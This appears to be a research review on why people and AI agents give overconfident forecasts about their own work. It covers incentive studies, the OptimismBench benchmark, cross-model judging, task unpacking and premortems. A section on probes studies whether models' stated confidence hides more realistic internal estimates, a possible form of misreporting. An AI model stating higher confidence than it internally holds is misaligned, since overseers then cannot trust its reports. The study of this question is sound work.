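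An agent may also appear to excuse itself because of the information available to it. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents from several companies worked in a chain, and each had to identify where a defect had entered. In chains of six companies, GPT agents were right 6 percent of the time when the defect came from their own company and 37 percent when it came from another. For Claude agents, the figures were 19 and 64 percent.

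This looked like loyalty to their own company, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared agents at the same positions in the chain. Agents close to the source saw the defect in the material they received, so they blamed someone earlier. Accuracy depended just as heavily on position when the whole chain belonged to one company. Differences in what the agents saw cannot explain Li and colleagues' result, because their models saw the same record in both roles.

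Nakayashiki's experiment is also relevant to whether agents dismiss failures too easily. With the irrelevant note, the models almost always kept using the better tool after it failed once by chance, which was the right choice. The experiment does not show whether they would also dismiss a failure that was likely to happen again.

Agents that have a memory could therefore plausibly explain away past failures, but whether this makes their forecasts optimistic is untested. It is unlikely to be the main cause of the overconfidence found so far, because agents remain overconfident when they judge another model's work, whereas Buehler and colleagues' observers were not optimistic about other students' work. Agents also do not consistently favour their own work. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches estimates 23 points higher than it gave those from other model families,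 but Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT's patches estimates 19 points higher than it gave its own.

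## Motives and incentives in people and in agents

The habits of thought described so far could mislead even a forecaster with nothing to gain. But people usually want their work to go quickly, and sometimes they benefit from saying it will. Either motive could make their forecasts more optimistic. An AI agent has no such stake, but its training may have rewarded confident answers, which could have a similar effect.

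### Wishes and rewards in human forecasts

In 1997, Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald published a telephone survey on when people expected to file their tax returns. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker report in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (2008) that people expecting a refund filed an average of 12 days later than they had predicted, while people expecting to owe tax filed only 4 days later than predicted. The two groups filed at about the same time, so the prospect of a refund seems to have changed people's forecasts more than their behaviour. However, people owed refunds may differ from other taxpayers in ways that also affect their forecasts.

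The same three psychologists avoided that problem with an experiment on word puzzles. Students practised on two puzzles, then predicted how long the next would take. The researchers offered some students money for finishing quickly, and offered some of that group up to $4 more for an accurate prediction. Brunnermeier and colleagues read some of the results from a graph, so the figures are approximate.

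| Payment | Predicted minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| For speed | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| For speed and an accurate prediction | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Paying for speed made students about a minute faster but shortened their predictions by more than two minutes. Paying for accuracy as well removed the optimism.

Byram's 1997 origami experiment had a similar result. One group earned $4 for finishing among the fastest quarter, less for slower times, and nothing for the slowest. The other group received $3 regardless of speed. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that the group paid for speed predicted an average of 6.7 minutes and the other group 10.1, but both took 9.8 on average. The median time was a minute shorter in the group paid for speed, so the money may have helped a little.

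People may also want a task to be short because it is tedious. In another of Byram's experiments, people predicted that assembling a computer stand would take 66 minutes when they thought they might have to do it some day. Six months later, just before some of them had to build it, the average prediction was 48 minutes, but the job took them 76. Wishful thinking could explain the drop in predicted time, although reading the instructions a second time may also have made the job look easier.

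The evidence is less consistent than these experiments suggest. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995), a master's thesis, reports two similar puzzle experiments with $25 prizes for the fastest students and for the most accurate forecasters. In the first, the speed prize had no effect on optimism, but this was a weak test because students offered the prize did not report caring significantly more about finishing quickly than other students did. The accuracy prize made forecasts worse. Students competing for it underestimated their times by two minutes, while the others were about right. This difference arose mainly because the students competing for accuracy worked more slowly. In the second experiment, the accuracy prize did not have this effect, and the speed prize shortened both the predicted and actual times.

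MacDonald also recorded what students were thinking. Those offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to work out the average of their past times, and those offered a prize for speed were more likely to dismiss their past times and expect to improve. So what people want may affect their predictions partly by leading them to neglect past results, the tendency Buehler and colleagues described. The motivational and cognitive explanations can therefore both be true.

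People paid to be accurate might also just report their beliefs more honestly. Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether optimistic forecasters believe their forecasts by asking sports fans and neutral people to predict results. Even with large incentives, fans were much more likely than neutrals to predict that their favourite team would win. Optimism was also strong among people whose later answers suggested that they believed their predictions. The study shows that people can sincerely believe that what they hope for will happen, but it is not evidence about planning, because fans cannot make their team win.

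### Predictions about other people's work

If wishful thinking causes optimism, people should be more realistic about tasks they have no stake in. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial study were too pessimistic, but later results are mixed. Brunnermeier and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds in which people underestimated how long novices would take, and the most experienced forecasters underestimated the most. They also report that Byram found that predictions did not improve when people made them as observers.

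Hinds's result is hard to explain by motive, since an expert gains nothing from believing that a beginner will be quick. Experts may have forgotten how hard the task was at first. The caution of the observers in Buehler and colleagues' study is also weak evidence for a motive. They had no stake in the task, but they also had not made the plan, and either difference could explain their caution.

### Optimistic reports without optimistic beliefs

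A forecaster may also report an optimistic figure without believing it. Suppose a contractor expects a job to cost €100,000 but tells the client €80,000 to win the contract. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation. Teaching the contractor to think about past projects would achieve nothing, because the contractor already knows what those projects cost. A penalty for low forecasts might work at once, because the contractor would only have to report the €100,000 estimate.

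If incentives matter, overruns should depend on how clients choose and pay their contractors. *Planning for the planning fallacy* compares forecasts with results in two sets of projects and finds that contractor selection and procurement systems influence performance. The second set showed little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration, which the paper takes as evidence against a purely cognitive explanation. That seems right, but it does not establish deception, because the projects with accurate forecasts might have been more routine, or their planners might have had better information.

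### What could act as a motive in an agent

An agent could be optimistic without wanting anything, because training can favour some kinds of statement over others. Many developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check automatically. Suppose an agent has a probability p of being correct and states a probability q. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, then

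expected reward = p

whatever the agent states. An agent with a 35 percent chance of success does equally well by stating 35 percent or 95 percent. Training of this kind therefore gives the agent no reason to be calibrated, but it doesn't directly favour overconfidence either.

A small extra reward for sounding sure would change that. If people rating the answers prefer confident ones, and this adds b × q to the reward, then

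expected reward = p + b × q

which is highest when the agent always states 100 percent, however small b is. Developers can instead reward calibration itself, which removes this problem in principle.

The first half of this argument has some support. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that rewarding only correctness can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves, because a confident wrong answer scores the same as a cautious wrong one. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was trained in roughly this way to predict world events. Its stated confidence averaged about 50 percent, but it was right about 37 percent of the time. This doesn't show that the rewards caused the overconfidence, since the model might have been overconfident before that training.

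The way people choose agents could also favour inflated estimates. If a company gives each job to whichever agent states the highest chance of success, it will tend to pick agents that overestimate, even if the agents don't know they are competing. Similarly, a client who takes the lowest bid tends to pick contractors who underestimate the cost.

### OptimismBench and the effect of post-training

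Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure whether training makes models optimistic. They wrote 60 short scenarios about other people, such as a clothing shop considering online sales or a student preparing for an exam. For each scenario, they asked a model for the chance of a good outcome and, separately, for the chance of the corresponding bad one. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. The benchmark's main score, called Skew, is

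Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Usefully, this design doesn't require anyone to know the true probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. On that reading, 14 of the 16 models they tested were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

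But Skew does not measure optimism, because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100 and so rises by the same amount whether a model overestimates the chance of success or of failure. Suppose a shop has an even chance of making a profit online. A model that gives it a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure is far too optimistic, but its Skew is zero. If the model instead answers 40 percent for success and 70 percent for failure, its Skew is +10, even though it rates failure as more likely. The average answers of six models show that this matters in practice.

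| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Four of these models rated failure as more likely than success, and three of the four count as optimistic on the benchmark. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers but still classify the model as optimistic.

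A positive Skew is better understood as a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions. That could still matter for agents, because researchers usually ask them about success. If agents have the same tendency, researchers could cancel it by also asking about failure and averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure). For GPT-5.4, this lowers the estimate from 54 percent to about 49. This 5-point correction would be useful but small beside the 38-point gap that Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2-Codex.

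Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after post-training to find out where the tendency comes from. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. It rose by 54 points in the one Gemma pair and fell by 3 in the one Mistral pair.

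Post-training therefore had a large effect, but not always in the same direction, so this is weak evidence that making models helpful generally makes them optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, which other researchers have linked to overconfidence, while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness. Some of the comparisons are also unreliable because the base models, which had no post-training, often failed to give a usable answer. The base Mistral model gave one only 11 percent of the time, and two of the base Llama models did so about 60 percent of the time.

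The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. They rewrote the scenarios to be about "you" or a close friend, which changed the results by less than 2 points in the two models tested. They conclude that the bias does not come from flattery, but the test was weak because the user never expressed a hope for either outcome. The models were much more sensitive to the scenario's content. Adding one sentence of good news raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10.

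Skew disappeared when a scenario stated the relevant base rate, because the models repeated it. The choice of language made little difference. The type of question mattered more, at least in a small test of seven models on ten scenarios. Six of the seven gave scores that added up to less than 100 when asked how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, but all seven gave scores that added up to more than 100 when asked to rate opportunities and risks.

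Finally, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias, but an average estimate and a Skew are different quantities. If the average covered both kinds of question, a fall of 3.5 points would lower the Skew by 7. If it covered only questions about success, the effect on Skew depends on the answers to the other kind. The scenarios also have no true outcomes, so the test cannot measure whether the warning made the model more accurate.

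### Whether a different judge removes the bias

If agents were optimistic because they favoured their own work, a different model should judge it more realistically. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge their own and each other's patches. The table shows their average estimates of success and the actual success rates on the full set of 100 tasks.

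| | GPT-5.2-Codex's patches | Gemini 3 Pro's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex as judge | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 91% | 72% |
| Success rate on all 100 tasks | 35% | 22% |

Kaddour and colleagues describe GPT-5.2-Codex's higher rating of its own patches as self-preference. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, which passed more often on the full set, so both judges may have recognised that they were better. The two judges' estimates averaged 73 percent for their own patches and 71 percent for the other model's, so there is hardly any sign that models favour their own work.

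Using a different judge can still help or hurt. Replacing Gemini with GPT lowered the average estimate for Gemini's patches by 21 points, while replacing GPT with Gemini raised the average estimate for GPT's patches by 17, because GPT was the more cautious judge. Even so, GPT's estimate for Gemini's patches was 29 points above Gemini's overall success rate. GPT's AUROC on those patches was 0.39, worse than guessing, though the small sample makes that figure very uncertain.

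Unlike Buehler and colleagues' observers, these models were optimistic about anyone's work. That optimism could come from a general tendency to give high estimates, but not from a wish to see their own work succeed. If training produced that tendency, another model with similar training may well share it.

### Stated and internal estimates

An agent might also resemble the contractor, with more realistic information internally than in its stated estimate. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a small statistical model that makes predictions from another model's internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to forecasting questions would prove correct, then compared the probes' predictions with the model's stated confidence.

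| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes were much better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. When Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was 93 percent, for example, it was right 70 percent of the time. But the probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so its good calibration could come from those marks and not from a realistic estimate inside the model that the stated confidence exaggerated. For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating the stated confidence with the same marks might have worked as well.

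A test on mathematics problems supports this caution. Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with recalibrated stated confidence on a version of Qwen3-8B trained to be calibrated. The stated confidence had a slightly lower expected calibration error, at 0.125 against 0.143 for the probe.

The GLM results are better evidence of unstated information because AUROC also rose, which recalibration cannot normally cause. Some of the GLM models' written reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, which might have helped the probe. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the smaller advantage could be due to chance.

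So at least one model's internal activity contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. Misrepresentation would require the model to form a lower estimate and then report a higher one, and the model may never have used this information to form an estimate. The models were also answering questions about world events, so researchers would have to repeat the test on agents predicting the success of their own runs.

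The reasons a model gives for its forecast can also be incomplete. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from Eternis-Forecaster's prompt one at a time. In 107 of the 460 cases where this clearly changed the forecast, the written reasoning showed no corresponding change. They also found that a larger version of the model stated nearly the same confidence whether or not it reasoned first. Byram suggested that people motivated to finish quickly imagine scenarios that justify a short forecast, but in this model the written reasoning does not seem to produce the confidence.

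### Whether optimism is useful

One objection to correcting people's optimism is that more accurate forecasts might lead them to do less work. Someone who knew how long a thesis would take might never start, while a hopeful forecast could become a target that keeps them working.

*Finishing on time* (Buehler, Peetz and Griffin, 2010) reports four experiments that nudged people towards earlier or later predictions by first suggesting an early or late figure. The predictions affected when people finished tasks done in a single session, but not tasks that needed several sessions. An optimistic forecast seems to help people get started, but its influence fades on long projects, where the planning fallacy probably does the most harm.

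Brunnermeier and colleagues offer a different account of why optimism might be worth having. In their economic model, a person divides a task between two periods without knowing exactly how much work the second half will take. Work gets more unpleasant the more the person does at once, so the best plan is to spread it evenly. But people also dread work they expect to do, so believing that little remains makes them happier now. In the simplest version, the most satisfying belief is that the second half will take a third as long as it really will.

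Suppose each half of the task takes 30 hours on average. The optimist expects the second half to take 10 hours and the whole task 40, so works half of that, 20 hours, in the first period and has 40 left for the second. In the model, the unpleasantness of each period's work is half the square of the hours. The uneven split therefore totals 1,000 units, compared with 900 for an even split. But in the first period the optimist expects only 400, and the relief of expecting less outweighs the extra 100 units caused by bad planning.

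In this model, optimism is pleasant but delays the work, so the model does not support the idea that optimism sustains effort. The model correctly implies that payment for speed increases optimism and payment for accuracy reduces it, but the experiments showing these effects had already been published. It also implies that people with more realistic forecasts finish sooner, which the puzzle experiment did not confirm.

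People who need motivation can also get it from regular deadlines, without a false forecast. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which students had three weeks to proofread three texts. Students with weekly deadlines found more errors and earned more than students with a single deadline at the end.

For agents, the objection applies only if the forecast can influence the work. In Kaddour and colleagues' study and the AgentTime study, the forecasting was separate from the work, so correcting the forecasts could not have made the agents try less hard. Correction would not take away pleasant anticipation either, unless agents have feelings about future work, which none of these studies suggests.

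The risk is greater when the working agent sees its own forecast. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about whether to accept contracts closely matched the chances of success they stated, so lower estimates could make an agent turn down work. They might also make it give up too early, as GPT-6 Astra did on some of Arnal and colleagues' proofs.

No one has tested whether an agent's effort depends on its forecast. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same tasks with a randomly chosen high or low forecast in their instructions, then comparing how long they work, how often they give up and how often they succeed. Until then, it would be sensible to give corrected forecasts to the person or program managing the agent and leave them out of the agent's instructions.

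## Breaking the task into parts

A person who estimates a whole task at once may leave out some of the work. One remedy is unpacking, which means listing the parts before estimating the whole. A more laborious version, summing, means estimating each part separately and adding the results. Both methods use the inside view. They usually lengthen people's time forecasts, which helps only when the forecasts were too short.

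### Support theory

The idea behind unpacking comes from research on probability. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge an event's probability from its description. Asked how likely a death is to be "due to disease", people think of a few typical causes, such as cancer and heart attacks. A description that names diabetes, influenza, pneumonia "or any other disease" covers the same deaths, but it might remind people of causes they would have neglected, and so raise the probability they give (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014, *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*).

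In the theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose a planner's support for finishing on time is 6 and for finishing late is 2. The planner then judges the chance of finishing on time to be 75 percent. If a colleague lists some causes of delay, such as illness or a missing part, support for finishing late might rise to 4. The judged chance of finishing on time falls to 60 percent, although the planner has learned nothing new.

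In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans applied this idea to time estimates. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they were buying for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans also used a document-formatting task and a task in which people had to get ready for an imaginary date. Because the date was imaginary, that experiment could show whether estimates rose but not whether they became more accurate.

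Wiese and colleagues report that unpacking tasks reduced bias in Kruger and Evans's work, though less for tasks with few parts. Reducing average bias is a limited success, because adding a day to everyone's forecast could do the same. Other researchers found no reduction in the planning fallacy, including Huang (2021), who had online workers unpack a to-do list.

Checklists may be a more reliable way to unpack work that an organisation does often. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a comparison in which estimates were on average 10 percent too low for projects that used a checklist and 38 percent too low for projects that did not. Better-run projects may be more likely to use checklists, which could explain some of the difference.

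### Adding up separate estimates

In 2008, the psychologists Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt found that estimates for the parts of a task usually add up to more than a single estimate for the whole. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019) report in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* that summing reduced the error when people would otherwise have underestimated, but made them overestimate when they would otherwise have been about right.

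Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give figures for two experiments of this kind with office tasks, such as delivering letters and proofreading. In both, adding up estimates for the separate tasks gave a higher total than a single estimate for the whole set. This made the estimates less accurate in the first experiment, where people tended to overestimate. Their single estimates for two sets of tasks were 2 and 5 percent too high, and the sums were 9 and 10 percent too high. Adding up made the estimates more accurate in the second experiment, where people tended to underestimate. Single estimates were 13 and 26 percent too low, while one sum was about right and the other was 8 percent too low.

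The sums may be larger because people remember more of the work and because they tend to overestimate short tasks. Roy and colleagues found a similar gap when nobody had to remember a plan. They had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each part and the whole session had taken. The median estimates for the three parts add up to 11.0 minutes, but the parts took about 9.8. The median estimate for the whole session was 10.9 minutes, although it took 12.1 including the instructions.

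The first estimate also influenced later ones. People who had heard the news report first tended to overestimate its length, and they then gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session. Unpacking might therefore lengthen a forecast because the forecaster starts with a short part and overestimates it, even if the list uncovers no forgotten work.

The sum of the estimates for a task's parts can still be too low. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a project whose four parts need 100, 400, 50 and 50 hours, plus 20 percent for administration, for a total of 720 hours. A planner who forgets one of the 50-hour parts will estimate 660 hours. The estimates for the parts also need to be means, or the total will be too low, as it was for the commuter's drives.

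### The choice of parts

Hadjichristidis and colleagues showed that the effect of unpacking depends on which parts the forecaster has in mind. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. The instructions mentioned adding italics and boldface, which is quick, to some students and adding special phonetic characters, which takes longer, to others. They then asked 101 other students how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging, and mentioned either the first step or the last.

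| Task | Part mentioned | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | None | 8.5 minutes |
| Formatting | Italics and boldface | 6.2 minutes |
| Formatting | Special characters | 12.7 minutes |
| Date | None | 58 minutes |
| Date | Taking off jogging clothes | 74 minutes |
| Date | Putting on the chosen clothes | 49 minutes |

The averages for the date give men and women equal weight. In the formatting task, after the researchers adjusted for computer skills, only mentioning italics and boldface made a statistically significant difference compared with mentioning nothing. It shortened the estimates, which was the clearest effect of unpacking in that experiment.

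The order effect in the date task is harder to explain, because undressing takes only about four minutes. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that mentioning the first step makes people see the rest of the task as still ahead, so they imagine it more fully. In a follow-up, students who read about the first step reported picturing the task in more detail.

Mentioning more typical parts, showering and getting dressed, had no significant effect on estimates. But the average estimate was 65 minutes when the question mentioned showering, 58 when it mentioned getting dressed and 49 when it mentioned neither. With differences that large, the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that mentioning typical parts has no effect. Nobody carried out any of these tasks, so the experiments do not show which estimates were most accurate.

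In four experiments by Wiese and colleagues, people who planned backwards from the finish predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards. In the one experiment that recorded actual completion times, the backward planners' predictions were also less biased. These results don't necessarily conflict with the date experiment, where mentioning the last step gave the shortest estimates, because the tasks differed. Wiese and colleagues' participants wrote out a whole plan and predicted when they would finish, while the students in the date experiment read about one step and estimated how long they would need.

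### Software projects

Professionals often estimate software projects by adding up estimates of the parts, but the evidence for this method is mixed. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) had advanced programming students estimate their working time for whole projects and for the parts. Adding up the estimates for the parts improved accuracy in one of the two experiments but not the other, according to Jørgensen (2004) in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*.

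Jørgensen had seven teams at an IT consultancy estimate two real projects, which took 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project bottom-up, by adding estimates for activities such as design and testing, and the other top-down, by comparing the whole project with earlier ones. The bottom-up estimates missed by 23 percent on average for the larger project and 31 percent for the smaller one, compared with 45 and 55 percent for the top-down estimates.

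These results favour summing estimates of the parts. Six of the seven top-down estimates and four of the seven bottom-up estimates were too high, so adding forgotten work would not explain the advantage. Jørgensen points out that forgetting activities may even have helped the bottom-up teams by lowering their estimates. The teams were also more used to working bottom-up, and each average covers only three or four estimates. In an earlier study by Kjetil Moløkken, bottom-up estimates were more optimistic than top-down ones.

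Summing did lead the teams to spend more of their discussions on understanding the project, 49 percent when they estimated bottom-up compared with 31 percent when they estimated top-down. But it didn't make them better at judging how uncertain their estimates were. With both methods, they were on average 86 percent sure that the true figure would fall within their range, and it did so 43 percent of the time.

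Connolly and Dean also found that almost half of students' actual times fell in the top or bottom 1 percent of their estimated distributions, where only about 2 percent should have fallen. Breaking the projects into parts made no difference, but a procedure that encouraged students to set their upper and lower limits further apart did help.

### Multiplying the chances of success

A forecaster can also use the parts of a task to estimate its chance of success. If a task has ten required steps and each independently has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. This estimate is sensitive to both the 95 percent figure and the assumption that the steps are independent.

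| Assumption | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps at 95% | 60% |
| Steps always succeed or fail together | 95% |
| No two steps ever fail in the same run | 50% |
| A 3% risk of a misunderstanding that ruins every step, with other failures independent | 79% |
| One retry per step, with every failure noticed | 98% |
| One retry per step, with half of failures noticed | 77% |
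| A forgotten eleventh step at 95% | 57% |
| A forgotten eleventh step at 50% | 30% |
| Ten independent steps that are really at 90% | 35% |

The second, third and fourth rows show the effect of dependence between steps. In all three, each step works in 95 percent of runs, but the failures overlap to different degrees. When a single misunderstanding can make every step fail, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs succeed.

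A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking how likely each step is to work if all the earlier ones have worked. If each answer is 95 percent for a ten-step task, multiplying them gives about 60 percent, even if the steps depend on one another.

Retries help a lot, but only if the agent notices that a step has failed. In the table, a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is optimistic if the cause of the failure is still there. Agents often fail to recognise faulty code, so 77 percent may be more realistic than 98 percent for work without a reliable check.

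Leaving a step off the list has the same effect as giving it a 100 percent chance of success. That does little harm if the step is easy, but forgetting one that fails half the time makes the estimate for the whole task twice as high as it should be. Small errors in the estimates for the listed steps also compound. If an agent rates each of ten steps at 95 percent when the truth is 90 percent, it overestimates the task's chance of success by about 25 points.

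The agent's estimate can also depend on how finely it divides the work. If it rates every step at 95 percent out of habit and multiplies the ratings, the same task gets a 77 percent chance of success with five steps and 36 percent with twenty. Listing more steps could therefore reduce overconfidence without improving discrimination. The estimates would separate successes from failures better only if the agent listed more steps, or gave them lower chances, for tasks it would fail.

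### Steps to success and ways to fail

A list of steps and a list of ways to fail can describe the same risks but affect a forecast differently. Any one failure is enough to ruin a task, so the ways to fail are alternatives, like the causes of death in Tversky and Koehler's theory. Naming them should increase support for failure and lower the judged chance of success.

Success, by contrast, requires every step to go right, so the theory does not predict that listing steps will make people more cautious. Forecasters will probably become less confident if they multiply the chances of each step succeeding, but they may become more confident if they just read through ten manageable steps, because the list looks like a good plan. Wiese and colleagues cite research in which asking people for a detailed plan made their predictions more optimistic.

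Listing ways to fail can also make failure seem less likely if the examples are improbable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave a lower probability for death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than for death from disease in general. People seem to have focused on the named diseases, which are less common causes of death than cancer or heart attacks. An agent that lists only far-fetched failures might similarly become more confident of success.

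Adding up the chances of failure can cause the opposite error, overestimating the risk. If a task has ten independent ways to fail, each with a 5 percent chance, the sum is 50 percent, but the chance of at least one failure is about 40 percent. The sum is higher because it counts a run that fails in two ways twice.

### Agents' estimates by stage

Bai and colleagues required agents to break down their token forecasts by phase. The prompt told agents to estimate the tokens they would read while exploring the code, analysing it, writing the fix and testing it, and the tokens they would write along the way. All eight models still underestimated their token use, so asking for a breakdown was not enough to remove the bias.

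The study cannot show whether the breakdown helped, because the researchers did not compare it with asking for a single total. The version of the test without a worked example still included the breakdown.

The answer format may also have weakened the method. It put the totals first and the breakdown last, so an agent could choose a total and then divide it among the phases. Even in the human-written worked example, the phases add up to 1,263,500 tokens, slightly less than the stated total of 1,268,500, which shows that the format did not require a true sum.

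Estimating by stage could make token forecasts worse, because later stages use more tokens than they would on their own. In the earlier example, a run starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and takes 40 calls. Suppose an agent divides this run into four stages of ten calls and estimates each as if it were a new run. It would predict 190,000 input tokens per stage, or 760,000 in total. The actual total is 1.96 million, because every stage after the first has to re-read everything that came before. The last stage alone uses 790,000. The agent would miss more than 60 percent of the tokens even if it listed every stage and predicted the number of calls correctly.

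A better test would give the same agent the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, it would forecast only the total. In the second, it would list the stages and then forecast the total. In the third, it would forecast each stage, including the text carried over from earlier ones, and a program would add up the forecasts. Researchers should compare the size of the errors as well as the average bias.

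### The risk for time forecasts

Unpacking a task into parts could make agents' time forecasts worse, because recent agents mostly overestimate how long they will take. In the office experiment where people already overestimated, adding up estimates for the parts increased the error. The same could happen with agents if they especially overestimate short steps.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol divides a six-minute run into six one-minute steps. If it overestimates each step by a factor of three, its average bias in the AgentTime study, the estimates will add up to 18 minutes, the same as a single forecast for the whole run with that bias. But if it overestimates the short steps by a factor of 6.1, as GPT-5 did for very short tasks in Garikaparthi's tests, the total will be about 37 minutes.

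This is only an illustration, since the second factor comes from a different model and the AgentTime study found that overestimates depended little on task length. Listing the steps could also reveal repairs that an overly optimistic forecast left out, which would help with runs that go badly. But if an agent already forecasts 15 minutes for a six-minute run, adding more work to the forecast would usually make it less accurate.

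## Imagining failure in advance

People who predict how their own work will go seldom think about what might go wrong. In Buehler and colleagues' recordings, on average only 3 percent of a student's thoughts were about possible problems. A premortem makes a team think about these problems before it starts, by having it assume that its plan has failed and list the reasons.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for business projects. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

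1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others adds a different one, and they continue until the team has recorded them all.
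5. After the session, the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's main argument for the method is that people with doubts about a project are often reluctant to voice them, and the announcement of failure makes it safe to do so. In one session about software for military air campaigns, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

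None of the five steps involves making a forecast. *Planning 101*, an online primer on planning techniques, distinguishes finding and fixing possible failures from rescaling an estimate, and the two can interfere with each other. Suppose a team puts its chance of finishing on time at 80 percent when the true chance is 60. A premortem reveals a missing permit, and getting the permit early raises the true chance to 75. The original forecast is now only 5 points too high. If the premortem also frightened the team into lowering its forecast to 60 percent, the forecast would be 15 points too low. A team that changes its plan after a premortem should make a new forecast for the new plan.

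### The 30 percent figure

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says it found that people became 30 percent better at correctly identifying why things turn out as they do when they pictured the outcome as a settled fact. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 30 percent refers to the number of reasons people gave, so someone who would have listed ten reasons would list about thirteen. The researchers did not assess how good those reasons were, although many people have repeated the figure as a gain in accuracy.

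Imagining that the failure has already happened also seems to matter less than the name "prospective hindsight" implies. Mitchell and colleagues varied separately whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Certainty strongly affected people's explanations, which were longer and contained more specific events when the outcome was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future had little effect. A leader who said "this project is going to fail, so tell me why" might do as well as one who asked people to imagine looking back from next year.

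### Effects on confidence and on the risks people find

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) reports the best-known controlled test. The researchers gave 178 university students a plan for responding to an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique or did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

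*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) compared imagined failure with imagined success in an experiment where 53 students evaluated a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a security breach. Only the students who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, working in a group made no significant difference, so the effect on confidence does not seem to depend on the social benefits Klein describes.

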